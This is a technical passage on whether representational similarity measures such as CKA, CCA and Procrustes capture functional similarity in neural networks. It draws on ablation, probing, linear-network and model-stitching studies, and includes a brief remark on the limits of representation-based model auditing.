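Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested similarity measures against both standards. They silenced groups of units thought to carry information and examined how well each measure captured two effects, the change in what a linear decoder could recover from the representation and the change in the network's performance.

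All the measures they tested tracked decodability better than performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than methods based on regularised CCA, but their advantage was smaller when performance was the standard. (Regularised CCA adds a constant to the variance along every direction before it computes the correlations, which reduces the influence of faint directions. It also keeps CCA informative when a layer has more units than there are inputs.)

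Performance could be harder to track for several reasons. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA and CCA can both be written as the average agreement between linear decoders, which suggests that these measures should be linked more closely to decodability than to performance. Performance also depends on the weights of the later layers, as in the three-neuron example.

Centring may also contribute. The measures subtract each unit's average activation. A probe with an offset can compensate for any change in that average, but a network with fixed later layers can't. If an ablation sets units to zero, as in the 2022 experiments, part of the damage comes from removing their averages, and a measure that centres its data can't detect that part.

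The variance a feature explains is also an unreliable guide to how much the network uses it. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on controlled tasks and found that some features explained much more of the representation's variance than others with a similar role in the computation. In Transformers, for example, features needed earlier in the output tended to be represented more strongly. Removing such a feature would lower CKA far more than removing an equally useful one that was weakly represented.

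### Why PWCCA did well in 2021

PWCCA had the highest correlation with probe accuracy when Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, but the CCA-based methods performed poorly in 2024. The two results are compatible because the experiments damaged the layers in different ways, and the measures weight that damage differently.

Ding and colleagues deleted the smallest components first. CKA barely responds to these, while PWCCA gives them more weight. Silencing a unit removes its contribution to every component, including the large ones, so CKA and Procrustes can detect a change from the first unit silenced.

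Plain CCA, by contrast, barely distinguishes between groups of units of the same size. Suppose $k$ of a layer's $p$ units are silenced, there are plenty of inputs, and no unit's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. The mean CCA distance from the intact layer is then $k/p$, the share of units removed, as with deleted components.

With 16 groups of equal size, as in the 2022 experiments, the distance is 1/16 for every group, regardless of how much silencing that group harms the network. Regularisation makes the distances differ, but a light penalty would leave them close together.

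CKA and Procrustes respond more when a group accounts for more of the variance. If the active, selective groups that mattered most in the 2022 experiments also varied most, larger distances would have coincided with greater damage. This would favour CKA and Procrustes for a reason that has little to do with whether the network uses the information, since a high-variance group with no outgoing weights would produce the same distance.

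The standards also differed: the 2021 component-deletion test used only a probe, so PWCCA's success there concerns information a probe can read. PWCCA is also a different measure from regularised CCA, so a result for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

Procrustes and CKA may have a smaller lead on performance because no measure takes the later layers' weights into account. A better weighting of directions can help a measure track a layer's content, but the differences between measures matter less when the later weights decide much of the outcome.

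### One function, many hidden layers

Ablation studies show how far similarity and function come apart in particular networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far they can come apart in principle, for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Such a network computes

$$\hat y = W_2W_1x,$$

where $W_1x$ is the hidden representation. As in the argument for CCA, the output weights can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. The hidden layer has more freedom still when some parts of the input are irrelevant to the task.

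In the following example, the input consists of two numbers, $u$ for the animal and $v$ for the setting, both +1 or −1 as before. Three networks have these weights:

$$W_1^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1^B=W_1^C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^A=W_2^B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^C=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

Networks A and B both output $u$ for every input, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. But B's second hidden neuron varies with the setting and has nine times the variance of the first. The linear CKA similarity between A's and B's hidden layers is 0.11, and the Procrustes distance is 1.37 out of 2. Networks B and C have identical hidden layers, so their CKA is 1, but B outputs the animal and C outputs the setting.

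Braun and colleagues describe every solution to a task of this kind and distinguish four types by what they minimise besides training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

| Type of solution | What it minimises | Dot products between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing further | almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | size of the combined map $W_2W_1$ | almost unrestricted |
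| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations and of $W_2$ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues illustrated how loose the restrictions on general solutions are by choosing weights for which the hidden activations, drawn as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The network still solved its task of placing items in a hierarchy, but the dot products no longer reflected that hierarchy.

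Within each of the two minimum-norm types, solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so any two have a linear CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0. This is the ideal result for networks that differ only in seed. Comparing solutions of different types generally gives an imperfect score, even when they compute the same function. The two types coincide, however, when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

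To see how this affects common comparisons, they varied the weights at random within one type of solution, which changed the hidden layer but not the output on the training data. They repeated this ten times and tested how well one hidden layer linearly predicted another. On average, the scores were only slightly higher for two networks with the same function than for two with different functions, and the type of solution had a larger effect.

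Network B's hidden layer predicts network A's perfectly because it contains $u$, but A's layer explains only a tenth of the variance in B's. A researcher who compared the networks in only one direction could conclude that they are the same or that they have little in common, depending on the direction. Irrelevant activity produced the same asymmetry in the four-component layer.

In the random walks, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's function had not changed. A probe therefore has to be retrained each time the hidden layer changes, for the same reason that it has to be retrained for each seed.

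### When training favours similar hidden layers

If almost any hidden layer would work, it is puzzling that networks trained from different seeds often score as similar. Braun and colleagues looked for a requirement that would rule out arbitrary hidden layers. In their linear networks, good generalisation does not rule them out, because solutions with the lowest possible error on new data can still have arbitrary hidden layers. Tolerance of noisy inputs does not rule them out either, because it selects least-squares solutions, some of which have arbitrary hidden layers.

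Requiring a network to tolerate errors in its weights does narrow the choice of representation. If random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ are added to the output weights, the expected squared error in the output is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the hidden activations, which is $\sigma^2$ for network A and $10\sigma^2$ for network B. B's error is larger because its weight on the setting is no longer exactly zero, so the large irrelevant activation affects the output. In general, requiring this robustness selects the solutions whose representations have the smallest norm.

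Training methods that keep weights small could have a similar effect. Similarity scores may then track function reasonably well among ordinary trained networks, even though the function itself doesn't require them to. Braun and colleagues regard this as an inductive bias, a tendency of the training procedure that researchers shouldn't assume without justification.

To check how much of this carries over to nonlinear networks, they trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then used optimisation to reshape the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. This doesn't show whether the network's answers on new images changed.

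Changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights, were enough to hide the structure of the task in the dot products. When the weights were noisy, networks with added, duplicated or rescaled neurons got worse faster than the originals, as the linear theory suggests. Duplication did less harm because the errors in the copies partly average out.

These results show that two networks can have the same function and very different hidden layers. But the elephants came from optimising for them, and the results don't show how often such differences arise between independently trained networks.

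### Sufficient but not necessary

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) ask when similar representations guarantee similar function. Their answer depends on usable information, which is what a given class of maps, such as rotations or all linear maps, can extract from a layer. If only a nonlinear function can recover a label, information about the label is present in the layer but not usable by a linear probe.

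For representations, their score measures how well the permitted maps $\psi$ can turn each layer into the other:

$$R^2_{A\to B}=1-\min_{\psi}\frac{\|B-\psi(A)\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2},\qquad S_{\mathrm{rep}}=\min\left(R^2_{A\to B},\,R^2_{B\to A}\right).$$

For function, they use model stitching. They run one network up to layer $A$, pass the activations through a small trained adapter $s$, and feed the result to the later layers $h_B$ of the other network. The score is the accuracy ratio

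$$S_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{accuracy of }h_B\text{ on }s(A)}{\text{accuracy of }h_B\text{ on }B},$$

again taking the lower value of the two directions. If the second network is normally right 80 per cent of the time, a ratio above 0.95 means that it is still right more than 76 per cent of the time with the other network's activations.

The proof of the guarantee is short. If a permitted map turns $A$ into $B$ exactly, then $h_B$ receives the same activations as before and gives the same answers. The same holds in the other direction. The guarantee covers every task whose correct answer depends only on the input, and it needs three conditions:

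- The same input always produces the same activations. A network that silences units at random while it runs would violate this.
- Applying one permitted map after another gives a permitted map. Linear maps meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed depth generally don't, because stacking two of them makes a deeper one.
- The match is exact.

The last condition matters most when a score is slightly below 1. In the earlier layer with variances of 100, 10, 1 and 1, the fourth component carries the label. Deleting that component leaves $S_{\mathrm{rep}}$ at 111/112, or 0.991, but the accuracy ratio would be 0.5 if the intact network was always right on two equally common classes.

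A perfect match in function does not imply a high $S_{\mathrm{rep}}$. For networks A and B, $S_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is 0.1 with linear maps because A's hidden layer lacks the setting, but each network's output weights can work with the other's hidden layer without any loss.

Networks B and C are consistent with the guarantee, even though their identical hidden layers lead to different outputs, because Almudévar and Ortega use "function" in a narrower sense than Braun and colleagues do. B's hidden layer can replace C's in network C, and the other way round, so the two layers support the same tasks. The guarantee is therefore about the information available in a layer, not what the network does with it, even though stitching uses a real network's later layers to test it.

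The theory was tested on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures. As the representational score approached 1, the share of pairs with an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational scores also had accuracy ratios above 0.95, as expected if networks can share task-relevant information while keeping different irrelevant details.

The agreement near 1 suggests that in ordinary classifiers the information needed for the task is seldom entirely in a faint direction. It does not close the gap in the proof, because a pair built like the four-component layer would still not show this agreement.

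Stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. An early layer contains everything a later layer of the same network computes, but the later layer may have discarded details that can't be recovered. A high score in a single direction is therefore weak evidence that two layers are equivalent.

Agreement also depended on how detailed the task was. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 broader groups. With the same networks and layers, the accuracy ratio was almost always at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes. Two layers can therefore count as functionally similar for one task but not for a more detailed one.

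Almudévar and Ortega compared familiar similarity measures with the representational score that permits rotations and uniform scaling. CKA agreed closely with that score ($R^2$ of 0.94 across pairs), while representational similarity analysis reached 0.91 and SVCCA 0.65. The comparison covered only fully connected networks. $R^2$ also describes the average trend, so a high value doesn't ensure that CKA falls when a small but important direction disappears.

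The experiments used supervised image classifiers, none of them Transformers, and paired only networks of the same broad type. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* had already examined the question in language models in 2023. It trained small Transformers to explore how much analysing representations reveals about how a model makes its predictions. One practical reason it gives for studying this is to audit models for unsafe behaviour. Networks B and C illustrate the risk for an auditor, since a model could match a trusted one at a hidden layer and still behave differently.

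### How a function is spread over neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that two networks can also have matching outputs and high similarity scores but distribute computation differently across their neurons. They treat each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the stimuli, and test whether the neurons form separate clusters or a continuum. CKA and Procrustes instead compare point clouds in which each point is an input.

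They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with an extra term that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. As they raised its weight from 0 to 50, accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent, but their score for how well the arrangement of neurons matched the original fell from 1.00 to 0.28. CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis stayed above 0.93 up to a weight of 10. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.28, which was measured at a weight of 50.

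CKA and Procrustes have this insensitivity by design. Suppose one neuron follows $u$ and another follows $v$. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives two neurons that follow $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, so each responds to both the animal and the setting. CKA between the original and rotated layers is exactly 1. Choosing a measure that ignores rotations means treating such differences as unimportant. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that these measures were not designed to establish that two networks work the same way inside.

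There is also some evidence that the specialised and ordinary networks differ in behaviour as well as in how their neurons are arranged. Across 20 seeds for each version, the two handled blurred digits differently, at the 5 per cent significance level. If that difference holds up, the similarity scores missed something that affects behaviour, so they also fail by the standard of out-of-distribution accuracy.

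They also compared small groups of neurons with the full population they came from, mostly in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Scores were already close to their maximum with 5 per cent of the neurons, chosen to be informative. CKA and representational similarity analysis gave scores close to the maximum even when the neurons were chosen at random. A high score therefore doesn't mean that most neurons in a population contribute to the match.

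In one set of recordings from mice looking at striped patterns, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the sample came from a few clusters of similar neurons instead of the whole range. The correlation-based similarity scores generally stayed high, so they largely missed the loss that the classifier detected.

### The case for probe-based tests

Probes have a practical advantage over ablations because a researcher can record a layer's activations once and train a probe after each change to them, whereas each ablation requires rerunning the rest of the network. The difference in computation is small for modest networks but grows with the size of the network and the number of ablations. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues designed their grouping of units so that all their experiments would run on a laptop.

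Probes also require activations from only a single layer. They can therefore be used on brain recordings, where nobody can rerun the rest of the brain on altered data, and on published activations, which are often available without the network that produced them. A probe can also adapt to the damaged layer, while the network's later layers are fixed. Those layers receive activations unlike any in their training, so a drop in performance may reflect that mismatch as well as missing information.

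The most important argument is that people may want to use a layer for a purpose other than the one the network's later layers were trained for. People commonly train a new classifier on top of a pretrained BERT, for example to classify film reviews. For them, the probe in the 2021 deletion test is a fair approximation of the intended use, and it doesn't matter that the pretrained network itself doesn't use sentiment. In the three-neuron example, anyone who wants to know where a photograph was taken needs neuron 3, even though the existing network has no use for it.

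A researcher who wants to explain why a particular network gives its answers needs the ablation test, because it shows which information the network uses. If an ablation harms the network's performance but a similarity measure gives a low distance between the original and ablated representations, that is a failure of sensitivity, even if a new probe can still recover the label from a copy elsewhere in the layer.

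Both standards can be applied to the same damage. For example, one could delete components from a middle layer of a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, project what remains back into the original 768 dimensions, and let the later layers process it. At every step, one could measure the accuracy of both the network's own answers and a new probe. If both fell while CKA stayed below its detection threshold, one could no longer defend CKA by arguing that the network never used the lost information.
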